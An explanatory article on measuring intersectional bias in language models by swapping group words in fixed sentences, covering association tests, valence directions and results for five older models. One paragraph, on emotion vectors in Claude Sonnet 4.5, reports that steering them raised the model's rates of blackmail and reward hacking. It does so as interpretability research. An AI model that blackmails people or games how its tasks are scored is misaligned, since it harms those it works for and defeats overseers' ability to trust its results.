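# Measuring intersectional bias in language models by changing group words in a fixed context

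## What is held fixed, what is varied and what is scored

Language models are programs that predict text, and people use them to write, answer questions and help with decisions about other people. Because the models learn from text that people wrote, they also pick up associations between social groups and particular traits, jobs or feelings. A common way to look for these associations is a substitution test, in which a researcher changes only the words in a sentence, question or document that say who a person is, then compares what the model does with each version. An intersectional test varies several of these words together, such as a word for race and a word for gender.

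Take the phrase "a [white/black] [male/female] person". Filling both slots in every possible way gives four versions:

| | male | female |
|---|---|---|
| **white** | a white male person | a white female person |
| **black** | a black male person | a black female person |

The fixed context is "a … person", and the words in the slots are group terms. Two versions that differ in only one group term form a matched pair. Of the four matched pairs in the table, two isolate race (one among men, one among women) and two isolate gender. "A white male person" and "a black female person" differ in both group terms, so comparing only those two can't show which term mattered.

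The number of versions grows quickly as attributes are added. The audit *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) crossed age, gender and nationality, which gave eight versions of each request for advice. *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context* (Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan, 2023) crossed twelve attributes, which gave 4,096 sentences.

### Why race and gender go into the same sentence

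The argument for looking at combinations comes from law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, examined how American courts handled discrimination claims by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all the Black women it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. The court saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, all of them white, before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another race case against the same employer. It refused to consider the two claims together, saying this would create a "super-remedy" that the drafters of the law had not intended.

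Crenshaw argued that white women's experience had come to define sex discrimination and Black men's had come to define race discrimination, so Black women were protected only as far as their experience matched one of the two. She wrote that the intersectional experience "is greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and her term for the problem, intersectionality, is still used.

A test of a language model can have the same gap. If a model that screens job candidates rejects only the Black women, a researcher who compares "a black person" with "a white person", and then "a female person" with "a male person", never tests the combination. In *We Don’t Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024) generated stories with one English and one Swedish model and found that dominant identities were often the default. If the screening model treats "a female person" much as it treats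 "a white female person", the researcher has unknowingly tested white women.

Averages can also hide a problem, even when the test includes all four versions. Suppose a model recommends 50% of white men, 60% of white women, 60% of Black men and 50% of Black women. The average is 55% for each race and each gender, so neither attribute seems to matter. Yet the rate for Black women is ten percentage points lower than for white women or Black men. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, and identifying one requires more than finding the lowest score.

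In *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models*, Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues (2021) thought combined bias was unlikely to follow any consistent rule, such as adding up the separate biases or taking the worst of them. They also cautioned that measurement does not cover the whole subject. That seems right, because Crenshaw was writing about courts, jobs and politics, and a table of four phrases captures only a small part of that.

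A researcher testing a model can produce as many Black female versions as white male ones, which avoids a problem that arose in *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, another of Crenshaw's cases. The court let the plaintiff rely only on statistics about Black women, and the company had too few of them for the statistics to show a disparity.

### How a model processes the four phrases

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In their example, the word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, the system picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model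 learns its probabilities by predicting the next token in a very large body of text. If "The professor said that" is usually followed by "he" in that text, the model may learn to associate professors with men.

Before making a prediction, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. Older systems used static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word. Current models build contextual embeddings, which depend on the surrounding words. An earlier draft of the same textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". The word "it" means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, so one fixed vector for "it" can't distinguish the two meanings.

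A model builds these embeddings in layers, from about 12 to 96 or more. At each layer a mechanism called attention mixes into each token's vector some of the vectors of other tokens. Leaving out several refinements, and treating each word as one token, the mix for the last word of "a black female person" is:

new "person" = w₁ × "a" + w₂ × "black" + w₃ × "female" + w₄ × "person"

The weights w add up to 1, and tokens whose vectors are more similar to the current token's vector get larger weights. Replacing "female" with "male" changes the third term and the embedding of "person", although the word "person" stays the same.

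Most current models process text from left to right, so a token's embedding depends only on that token and those before it. The opening "a" therefore has the same embedding in all four versions, as does "black" whether "male" or "female" follows. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues placed "person" at the end because it is then the only word that is the same in every version and comes after both group terms. Some models, such as BERT, use context from both directions, and the last word's embedding can depend on the whole sentence in those models too.

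A word has one embedding per layer, so a researcher has to choose which to measure. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared embeddings of the same word across different sentences in three early models. The embeddings were less alike in higher layers, so the surrounding words affect them more there. The top layer is not necessarily the best one to measure, though. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) cites evidence that middle layers often yield more useful features than the final one.

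### What a swap can prove

Substituting group words works like a controlled experiment. Given the same input, a model computes the same embeddings and next-token probabilities each time, apart from tiny numerical noise. A researcher can also submit the second version to a model that has no record of the first, which is hard to arrange with a human recruiter. So if only "male" has become "female", the difference in the numbers comes from that word in that context. Generated text also varies by chance because the system samples its words, so the researcher has to collect many texts per version and compare averages.

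Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, write the two prompts as x = T(C, a) and x′ = T(C, a′), where C is all the content unrelated to the group, a and a′ are the two group values, and T is the template that combines the content with a group value. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the ideal result invariance, meaning that the outputs for both versions are identical under some chosen metric. The result depends heavily on the metric. A word-for-word comparison would count two answers as different even if they gave the same advice in different words, while a friendliness score would miss cases where two equally friendly answers assume different things about the person.

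A result for a word in a given context is also narrower than a result for the group, because some group terms have other meanings. "Black" is a colour, and Magee and colleagues point out that "disabled" often means switched off in technical writing.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious difficulty. Every swap is what they call a compound treatment, because it changes both the attribute and the wording that carries it. They gave the model DeepSeek-R1 919 medical cases and changed the patient's gender, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they instead left gender alone and had one sentence of each case paraphrased, the answer changed in 14.1%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the first rate. The gender edits did change those answers, but this doesn't show that gender was the reason, since a harmless paraphrase changed about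 as many.

Yang and colleagues propose comparing each swap with a neutral rewording of similar length. On a task that infers people's occupations from short biographies, this comparison showed a clear gender effect. The method can therefore find bias, but a raw count of changed answers is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

Some real differences between responses are appropriate. For example, a man and a woman who ask which cancer screenings they need should get different answers. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 matched pairs and labelled each one by whether race or gender affects what a correct response requires. A substitution test measures bias only where the group is irrelevant to the task, so a person has to judge whether it is relevant before the test begins.

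### Four places where a difference can appear

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* sorts bias measures by what they take from the model: embeddings, probabilities or generated text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this grouping. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) treats decisions separately from generated text, which brings the number of places to measure bias to four. The separation is useful because a model can write politely about everyone and still choose unequally between them.

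The first thing a researcher can score is the embedding. They take the vector for "person" from each of the four versions and check whether it is closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. This requires access to the model's internals.

The 2023 survey compares the token probabilities a model predicts after "The man was known for" with those it predicts after "The woman was known for". These probabilities are the data, so the model doesn't need to generate any text.

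Generated text is closer to what users see. Magee and colleagues used openings such as "An autistic Muslim man", generated 100 sentences from each, and had a classifier score how positive the sentences were. Devinney and colleagues asked for stories about people such as "a Muslim woman" going shopping, and found that refusals to write one were also informative. Llama 2, the English model, refused so often that only 3,239 of 6,275 texts remained after they removed the refusals. Measures based on generated text also work on commercial systems where only the output is available.

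The last place a score can come from is a decision, such as whether to approve a loan or which of two people a question refers to. Researchers often obtain the decision by comparing the probabilities of two answer tokens, as Jurafsky and Martin do with "positive" and "negative" to classify the tone of a sentence. Scores from text, answers and decisions are behavioural measures.

A swap that changes one measure may not change another. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a swap lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, but the answer is still yes. Differences in embeddings can be even less closely tied to behaviour. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) distinguishes whether a model represents a person's identity from whether it uses that information. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt barely changed the model's predictions of people's opinions. On one item, two age groups'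 actual opinions differed by 11 points, but the predictions differed by 1.7.

Results from one kind of output may not apply to another. Demir and colleagues note that multiple-choice and yes/no tests cannot detect differences that appear only in free text, which is what most people use these models to produce.

### Liking, belief and treatment

Many of the internal tests score valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant people find a word or thing. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) traces the idea to research from the 1950s, in which people rated words on scales between opposites and a few dimensions accounted for much of the variation in their ratings. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) describes later ratings of 13,914 English words on a scale from 1 to 9, in which "happiness" and "vacation" scored 8.5 and "rapist"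 scored 1.3.

Psychologists use valence to study attitudes, meaning liking or disliking a group. The Implicit Association Test, introduced in 1998, measures how readily people pair names with pleasant or unpleasant words. Participants paired European American names with pleasant words more readily than they did African American names. For a language model, "attitude" is shorthand for a similar pattern of association and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

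A stereotype is a belief that members of a group share some trait. The 2023 survey uses the term only for negative generalisations, such as the association of "Muslim" with "terrorist", though in ordinary use a stereotype can also be flattering. A model can stereotype a group without expressing dislike of it. In an example from the survey, a model advises a male data engineer on identifying useful data sources and a female one on developing technical skills. The second answer assumes that the woman lacks skills the man already has, but a valence score might well miss this because nothing in the answer is unpleasant.

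Discrimination is unequal treatment, as when a model recommends one of two equally qualified candidates because of a group term. The survey calls this direct discrimination. In indirect discrimination, a neutral-looking detail such as a postcode stands in for the group. Swapping group terms is well suited to detecting direct discrimination but can easily miss the indirect kind, because a postcode in the fixed context is the same in every version and any harm it does affects them all equally.

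## Scoring pleasantness inside a model

The first valence tests for word embeddings copied the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys as fast as they can. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other key with unpleasant words. In another round, flowers and insects swap keys. Someone who associates flowers with pleasant things will be faster in the first round, and the gap in speed measures the association.

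Psychologists report the gap as an effect size, Cohen's d. Here it is the difference between the average response times (after taking logarithms) divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The original 1998 study found a d of 1.35 for the harmless preference for flowers over insects, and 1.17 for the preference for European American names.

### From response times to angles between words

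Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, carried the test over to static embeddings. (*Science* published the paper in 2017, and later work usually gives that date.) A word vector has no response time, so they used cosine similarity instead, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

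The dot product a · b multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Their Word Embedding Association Test takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as 25 flowers and 25 insects. It also takes two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. Each target word w gets a score:

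s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size then compares the two target sets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A permutation test checks whether chance could easily produce a difference this large. The researcher pools the 50 target words, splits them at random into two new sets of 25, recomputes the difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a bigger difference than the real one. For flowers and insects, d was 1.50 and p was about 10⁻⁷, and for the two sets of names, d was 1.41.

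The embeddings' d of 1.41 doesn't show that they were more biased than the people, whose d was 1.17. Caliskan and colleagues warn against this conclusion because the subjects "in our experiments are words, not people". Also, d measures how cleanly two sets separate, so it can be large even when the difference between their scores is tiny. If every flower scored 0.101 and every insect 0.100, d would be 2, the highest value possible for two sets of equal size.

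The same paper has a single-category form of the test, which scores one word without needing a second set to compare it with:

d(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) ÷ standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all words x in A and B

With female and male words as the attributes, the scores for 50 occupations had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none).

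In *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020) replaced the gender words with pleasant and unpleasant ones. They also added a p-value, computed by shuffling the attribute words because there is only one target. Their check, ValNorm, scores a list of words that people have rated for pleasantness and correlates the scores with the ratings. For seven sets of English static embeddings, the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.88. Later studies have mostly used a list of 399 words that college students rated for a 1986 study. People agree closely about such words, with ratings from three separate studies correlating at 0.97 or higher.

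The association test itself faces two objections. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias. Toney-Wails and Caliskan reply that using at least eight words per set, as the original method did, mitigates the weaknesses identified in the 2019 work. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) note that little research has examined how accurately biases in language can predict people's implicit attitudes. The 2017 paper reproduced the direction of every human result it tested, but predicting how strong each attitude is would be harder.

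### Why cosine fails in the upper layers

Cosine similarity works much worse on contextual embeddings. In the top layer of GPT-2, any two embeddings have a cosine above 0.99, whatever the words mean. The vectors lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, traced this to a few very large numbers in each embedding. In the top layer, 8 of the 768 numbers account for more than 80% of the vector's length.

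High cosines wouldn't be fatal on their own, since the association tests use differences between cosines and then rescale them. The trouble is that the large numbers also vary from word to word for reasons that have little to do with what the word means. Suppose embeddings had three numbers and only the third reflected valence:

| Word | Embedding | Cosine with "gift" |
|---|---|---|
| gift | (10, 0, 1) | 1 |
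| love | (10, 3, 1) | 0.958 |
| murder | (10, 0, −1) | 0.980 |

"Gift" is closer to "murder" than to "love" by cosine similarity. The third number alone would correctly place "gift" closer to "love", but a difference of 3 in the second number outweighs it.

Wolfe and Caliskan put each of the 399 words into the sentence "This is WORD" and ran a ValNorm-style check on GPT-2. In the top layer, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.32. It rose to 0.76 after they removed the eight directions along which the embeddings varied most, which shows that the embeddings already contained the valence information. The removed directions seem to serve another purpose, since they carried information about the grammar of the sentence and helped to predict the next word's part of speech.

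Eight of ten association tests on GPT-2 also showed larger biases after the removal. A low bias score from cosine similarity in an upper layer may therefore mean that the measure isn't working. But someone has to decide how many directions to remove, and for some tests, especially those using names, the effect size changed with that number.

### Learning a valence direction

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues left the embeddings as they were and looked for the direction that best separates pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Their method has five steps:

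1. Give the model 50 seed words one at a time, with no context except the marker that opens every input. Half are pleasant, such as "love", "rainbow" and "diploma", and half are unpleasant, such as "murder", "filth" and "divorce". All 50 come from the 2017 association test. Record each word's embedding at the chosen layer.
2. Train a linear support vector classifier on the 50 embeddings. It finds a flat boundary between the two sets and, out of all such boundaries, chooses the one with the widest gap to the nearest words.
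3. Take the classifier's weight vector u, which is perpendicular to the boundary. This is the valence direction.
4. Take the embedding v of "person" from a test sentence and compute its projection, S(v) = (v · u) ÷ (u · u).
5. Compare two groups of sentences with d, using projections in place of cosines.

The classifier avoids the problem with "gift" and "murder" because it can give almost no weight to a large number that doesn't help separate the seed words.

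In a two-dimensional example, the pleasant seed words are "cheer" at (3, 1) and "health" at (3, 3), and the unpleasant ones are "crash" at (2, 0) and "grief" at (0, 1). The closest words from opposite sets are "cheer" and "crash", and the boundary with the widest gap runs midway between them. The classifier's rule is x + y − 3, which gives 1 for "cheer", 3 for "health", −1 for "crash" and −2 for "grief". The weights on x and y are the valence direction, u = (1, 1), so u · u = 2.

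Now take four invented embeddings of the word "person":

| Phrase | Embedding v | v · u | Projection S(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a young tall person | (3, 2) | 5 | 2.5 |
| an old tall person | (2, 2) | 4 | 2.0 |
| a young short person | (3, 1) | 4 | 2.0 |
| an old short person | (2, 1) | 3 | 1.5 |

The tall versions average 2.25 and the short versions 1.75, a difference of 0.5. The standard deviation of all four projections is 0.354, so d = 0.5 ÷ 0.354 = 1.41.

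The published formula divides v · u by the squared length of u (here 2), though one would normally divide by the length (here √2) to find how far v extends along u. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, reused the method without dividing at all. These differences in scaling don't affect d. Without division, the difference in the example is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.707, which again gives 1.41. The raw projections do change, so they aren't comparable between studies that scale them differently.

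The projection also leaves out the classifier's constant, which is −3 in the example, so a positive projection doesn't necessarily mean "pleasant". "Crash" has a projection of 1, but the classifier correctly labels it unpleasant. Leaving out the constant doesn't affect differences between projections, because the constant would shift every score by the same amount.

### How closely the scores follow human ratings

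Separating the seed words is weak evidence that the direction captures valence. With only 50 points in 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate any 25 of them from the other 25, even if the labels are shuffled. Convincing evidence has to come from a wider set of words.

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues used the 399 rated words and checked every layer of five fairly small models. The table shows the correlations with human ratings:

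| Model | Cosine, top layer | Classifier, top layer | Classifier, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| T5 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| XLNet | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| ALBERT | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The classifier beat cosine in the top layer of every model. The top layer was never the best one, but the researchers used it for their bias tests because the surrounding words affect an embedding most there. For GPT-Neo, the top layer was only slightly worse than the best layer. For RoBERTa, the top layer's correlation was 0.48, which means that the projections account for less than a quarter of the variation in people's ratings (0.48² ≈ 0.23). A bias score from that layer rests on a weak measure of valence, even if it has a large d or a tiny p-value.

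Zhang and colleagues repeated the check on four instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests. Because the models split some words into several tokens, the researchers had to choose which token to use. With the last token of each word, the correlations were 0.87 for Llama 3.1, 0.86 for Llama 3, 0.84 for Mistral and 0.75 for Qwen2.5. With the first token, they fell to between 0.37 and 0.71. This makes sense for models that process text from left to right, because they have processed the whole word only when they reach its last token.

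The 399-word list probably makes the method look better than it would on subtler differences. Most of its words are very pleasant or very unpleasant, and Wolfe and Caliskan report that correlations are typically highest on this list. Telling "vacation" from "vomit" is easier than ranking two mildly pleasant words, and many group terms may differ only mildly. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) used 44,728 words and still found a correlation of 0.71 for valence. For arousal (how exciting or calming a word is), the best correlation was 0.23. That study used a different method, so the word list alone doesn't explain the gap between 0.71 and the figures above. Its results still suggest that valence is relatively easy to recover even from ordinary vocabulary.

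Pleasantness is harder to score for rare words. Wolfe and Caliskan compared cosine scores from GPT-2 with existing ratings for nearly 14,000 words. The correlation was 0.70 for words that the model stores as a single token, but no higher than 0.46 at any layer for words that it splits into pieces. A rare group term could have the same problem, and an average over common words wouldn't reveal it.

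Small technical choices can matter as much as the choice of model. *RPAM* (2026) tested another measure of association against the same human ratings. For one version of Mistral, the correlation was 0.71 with one prompt template and 0.56 with another. In a separate comparison, leaving out a normalisation step changed the correlation from 0.79 to −0.37, so the measure tended to rank pleasant words below unpleasant ones. A correlation from one study therefore doesn't establish that a slightly different version of the method works.

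### Valence directions in newer models

Some 2026 studies derived a valence direction from short stories instead of single words. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a story of one to three sentences for each of nine emotional states. The story for joy is about an unexpected acceptance letter. They had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times, ran the paraphrases through the model under study, and averaged the last-token embeddings for each state. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the nine averages differed most. They chose the direction's sign so that joy came out positive, but the procedure doesn't otherwise select for valence.

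The direction still tracked sentiment. In Qwen3-4B, a randomly chosen positive film review scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one about 83% of the time. When the researchers replaced the content words in the stories with invented words but kept the grammar, the figure fell to about 52%, close to guessing. So the direction depends on what the stories mean and not just on their grammar.

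Radwan and colleagues then tested how much of the model's sentiment information lies along this one direction. They trained a separate classifier on the full embeddings to recognise positive reviews, and it scored 0.909 on the same scale, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. After they deleted the valence direction from the embeddings and retrained the classifier, it scored 0.907. The direction carries some sentiment information, but nearly all the same information is also present in other directions. In a bias test, therefore, two groups could have identical projections and still differ in sentiment along another direction. Finding no difference in projection is only weak evidence that a model represents two groups as equally pleasant, though a clear difference is still informative.

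The direction was very consistent across six sizes of Qwen3, with an average agreement of 0.995 out of 1. The average agreement between Qwen3 and other families was 0.585, mostly because of three older, smaller models, while agreement with Mistral-7B alone was about 0.94. Agreement was lower between layers within a model, and the directions at the input and final layers had a cosine of just 0.291.

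In 2026, researchers at Anthropic also found directions, called emotion vectors, for 171 emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The direction along which these emotions varied most had a correlation of 0.81 with human valence ratings. When the researchers strengthened or weakened particular emotion vectors while the model was running, its preferences changed and its rates of blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) rose. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it suggests that the model's behaviour depends on these directions.

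van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the correlational part on two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers ran both sets of stories through both models. They averaged the embeddings for each emotion and subtracted the patterns that also appeared in 40 neutral texts. The best correlations with human valence ratings were 0.76 for Apertus and 0.83 for Gemma, close to the result for Claude.

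The two models reached those peaks at very different depths. In Apertus, which has 32 layers, the correlation stayed near zero for the first half and passed 0.60 at layer 21. In Gemma, which has 42 layers, it peaked early. With the stories that Apertus wrote, Gemma's correlation was back near zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2 by the last layer.

The later layers may still represent valence despite such a collapse. Principal component analysis finds the largest differences between the emotions, and in those layers these may come from something other than valence. A classifier trained on labelled pleasant and unpleasant words might still detect valence there. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the overall arrangement of the emotions in Gemma stayed fairly similar from layer to layer, which fits this explanation.

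The valence direction was less stable. In Apertus, with stories it had generated, the directions at any two layers had a cosine of at most 0.49. Stories generated by Gemma gave cleaner directions in both models. A researcher who scores layer 24 should therefore learn the direction at that layer, and ideally check whether different seed words or stories lead to the same conclusion.

### What ordinary words leave untested about groups

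These checks show that a valence direction can rank words like "vacation" and "vomit" much as people do, but they are far weaker evidence about how well it ranks words like "Muslim" or "female". Toney-Wails and Caliskan describe their 399 words as not referring to social groups, although the list includes "woman" and "nazi". Even a dozen group terms would make up only 3% of the list, so a method could misjudge most of them and still have a high overall correlation.

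It's also unclear what a correct score for a group would be. People largely agree on how pleasant ordinary words are, and ratings in seven languages correlated with one another at between 0.83 and 0.96. When Toney-Wails and Caliskan tested embeddings in those languages, the associations of ordinary words were consistent but gender stereotypes varied. A researcher could compare a model's scores with the attitudes of a particular population, but that would only show whether the model resembles those people, whose attitudes may also be unfair.

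Another gap is that the classifier is trained and checked (on 399 words) using single words without context, but the bias test applies it to "person" at the end of a sentence. Wolfe and Caliskan offer some support for this step. They put words into sentences that matched their valence or clashed with it, such as "It is very pleasant to think of" followed by an unpleasant word. In the second-highest layer of GPT-2, the correlation with the words' own ratings was 0.77 in matching sentences and 0.55 in clashing ones. So the valence of the context affects the embedding of a later word, as the bias test assumes. But those sentences contain the word "pleasant" or "unpleasant", and a group term is usually a much weaker signal.

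Even an accurate valence score can be hard to interpret. "Sickness" is one of the unpleasant seed words, so "person" would probably score lower after "sick" than after "healthy". The lower score could reflect the unpleasantness of illness rather than any dislike of people who are ill. The same ambiguity affects group terms that describe hardship, some of which are close in meaning to seed words such as "poverty".

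Zhang and colleagues also note that their measure doesn't capture warmth or competence. A group that a model associates with kindness and incompetence could get the same valence score as one it associates with coldness and competence.

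## The twelve-attribute sentence test and its results

Once they had a valence direction, Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues could score the pleasantness of any sentence about a person. They wrote thousands of sentences, each describing someone with twelve words, and calculated how much each word shifted the score.

### How the sentences are built

Every sentence contains one word from each of these pairs, in this order:

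| Attribute | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| age | young | old |
| weight | thin | fat |
| height | tall | short |
| intelligence | smart | stupid |
| education | educated | ignorant |
| literacy | literate | illiterate |
| social class | affluent | destitute |
| race | white | black |
| sexual orientation | heterosexual | homosexual |
| religion | Christian | Muslim |
| gender | cisgender | transgender |
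| sex | male | female |

Choosing the first word of each pair gives "a young thin tall smart educated literate affluent white heterosexual Christian cisgender male person". Two choices in each of twelve slots give 2¹² = 4,096 sentences. The first word of each pair is the stereotypically favoured one, so a positive score difference fits the stereotype.

A model may represent a rare word poorly, so the researchers looked for pairs of words that are about equally common in English books. "Uneducated" is about a tenth as common as "educated", so they used "ignorant" instead, although it is closer to an insult. They couldn't balance every pair. "Christian" is about 14 times as common as "Muslim", and "transgender" is about 20 times as common as "cisgender". They kept "cisgender" because they found no better alternative.

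Each word appears in half of the sentences, so the same 4,096 sentences contain 2,048 matched pairs for each of the twelve attributes. Twelve separate experiments with 2,048 pairs each would need 49,152 sentences.

### Why the test scores "person"

The test scores the word "person" rather than the group words before it. Group words are hard to compare directly because they differ in more than pleasantness. Of "cisgender" and "transgender", for example, one is much rarer, and a model may split the two into different numbers of tokens. Combinations are harder still, because no single word means "black Muslim female". "Person" avoids both problems because it is the same word in every sentence. Its own pleasantness cancels out when one score is subtracted from another, so any remaining difference comes from the words before it.

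Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues measured the effect of context on embeddings, which earlier researchers had mostly treated as a nuisance. They relied on Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that a word's embedding becomes more similar in meaning to the surrounding words as it passes through a model's layers. If "transgender" has unpleasant associations in a model, the embedding of "person" should take on some of them when the two words appear together.

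"Person" comes last so that the test also works on models that process text from left to right, such as GPT-Neo. If the sentences began with "a person who is", such a model would give "person" the same embedding in all 4,096 sentences, and there would be no differences to measure.

The measure is indirect, so a score difference near zero doesn't show that the group word is neutral. A model could represent "homosexual" itself as unpleasant without this having much effect on its representation of "person".

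### What d means in this design

For each attribute, the effect size is:

d = (mean projection of "person" over the 2,048 sentences with the first word − mean over the 2,048 with the second word) ÷ standard deviation over all 4,096

Because the sentences form matched pairs, the numerator of d equals the average difference within pairs. The denominator does not account for the pairing, so it includes all the variation caused by the other eleven attributes. An attribute could therefore lower the score in every one of its 2,048 pairs and still have a small d if the other attributes change the score much more.

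In a balanced design like this one, an attribute's average effect accounts for d²/4 of the total variation in the scores. A d of 0.2 corresponds to 1%, 0.5 to about 6%, 0.8 to 16%, and the maximum of 2 to 100%.

These shares can't add up to more than 100%, so a larger share for one attribute leaves less for the others. In GPT-Neo, the twelve published values add up to about 87%, and the rest comes from particular combinations of words. Social class accounts for about 30% of the variation, with a d of 1.10. If the researchers had left it out and the other effects had stayed the same, the other values of d would have been about 20% higher, even with the same model. So a d from this test isn't comparable with one from a test that used different sentences, such as the 1.41 for European American and African American names in static embeddings.

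### Results for five models from 2019 to 2021

The five models are ALBERT, GPT-Neo, RoBERTa, T5 and XLNet. GPT-Neo is the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), but even GPT-3, which came out before it, had 175 billion. All five are now of historical interest, and their scores are no guide to the chatbots that people use in 2026. The table gives d for the three attributes with the highest averages and for four attributes whose direction depended on the model:

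| Comparison | ALBERT | GPT-Neo | RoBERTa | T5 | XLNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cisgender / transgender | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| affluent / destitute | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| heterosexual / homosexual | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| white / black | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| young / old | −0.68 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.67 | −0.04 |
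| male / female | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.93 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Christian / Muslim | 0.27 | −0.15 | −0.63 | 0.01 | −0.16 | −0.13 |

Gender identity has the highest average, 0.60, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The average comes almost entirely from ALBERT and RoBERTa, while the other three models have values between 0.09 and 0.24. RoBERTa also had the weakest valence measure of the five (its top-layer scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.48), and "cisgender" is a rare word, which makes its effect harder to trust.

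The result for sexual orientation is more convincing, even though its average is lower. All five models had a positive d, four of them at 0.35 or above, and "heterosexual" and "homosexual" are much closer in frequency. Social class is harder to interpret, because "destitute" describes a hardship that is unpleasant in itself.

The average for age is close to zero because differences in opposite directions cancelled out. "Old" was clearly more pleasant than "young" in ALBERT and XLNet, and less pleasant in the other three models. Religion is similarly mixed. The largest difference, in RoBERTa, favoured "Muslim" over "Christian", while the difference in ALBERT favoured "Christian". A study that tested only one of these two models would have reported a bias against Muslims or against Christians, depending on which it used.

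For sex, three models slightly favoured "male". Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues found this surprising, because psychologists have repeatedly found that people rate women as more pleasant than men (the "women-are-wonderful" effect). They suggest that the training text may portray women negatively. T5 favoured "female" by a large margin, which fits the psychological findings better.

For race, GPT-Neo and XLNet slightly favoured "black" (by 0.12 and 0.08). The researchers suggest this could be because English speakers tend to assume that an unspecified person is white and seldom add the word, so "a white person" and "a black person" aren't equally ordinary phrases. They didn't test this explanation, and the differences are so small that there may be little to explain.

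### Two pairs that can check the method

Some of the pairs can double as a check on the test itself. Most people would find "smart" more pleasant than "stupid" and "educated" more pleasant than "ignorant", so a test that carries valence over to "person" should give both pairs a clearly positive d. The results are:

| Comparison | ALBERT | GPT-Neo | RoBERTa | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
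| smart / stupid | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.48 |
| educated / ignorant | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.81 | −0.22 | −0.04 |

GPT-Neo and RoBERTa pass on both pairs. T5 fails on both, and its score for "person" was higher after "ignorant" than after "educated". Yet T5 had the best top-layer correlation with human ratings of single words, at 0.83. A valence direction can evidently work well on single words but pick up little from a string of adjectives. T5's d of −0.93 for sex is therefore hard to interpret, because it's unclear what the score measures.

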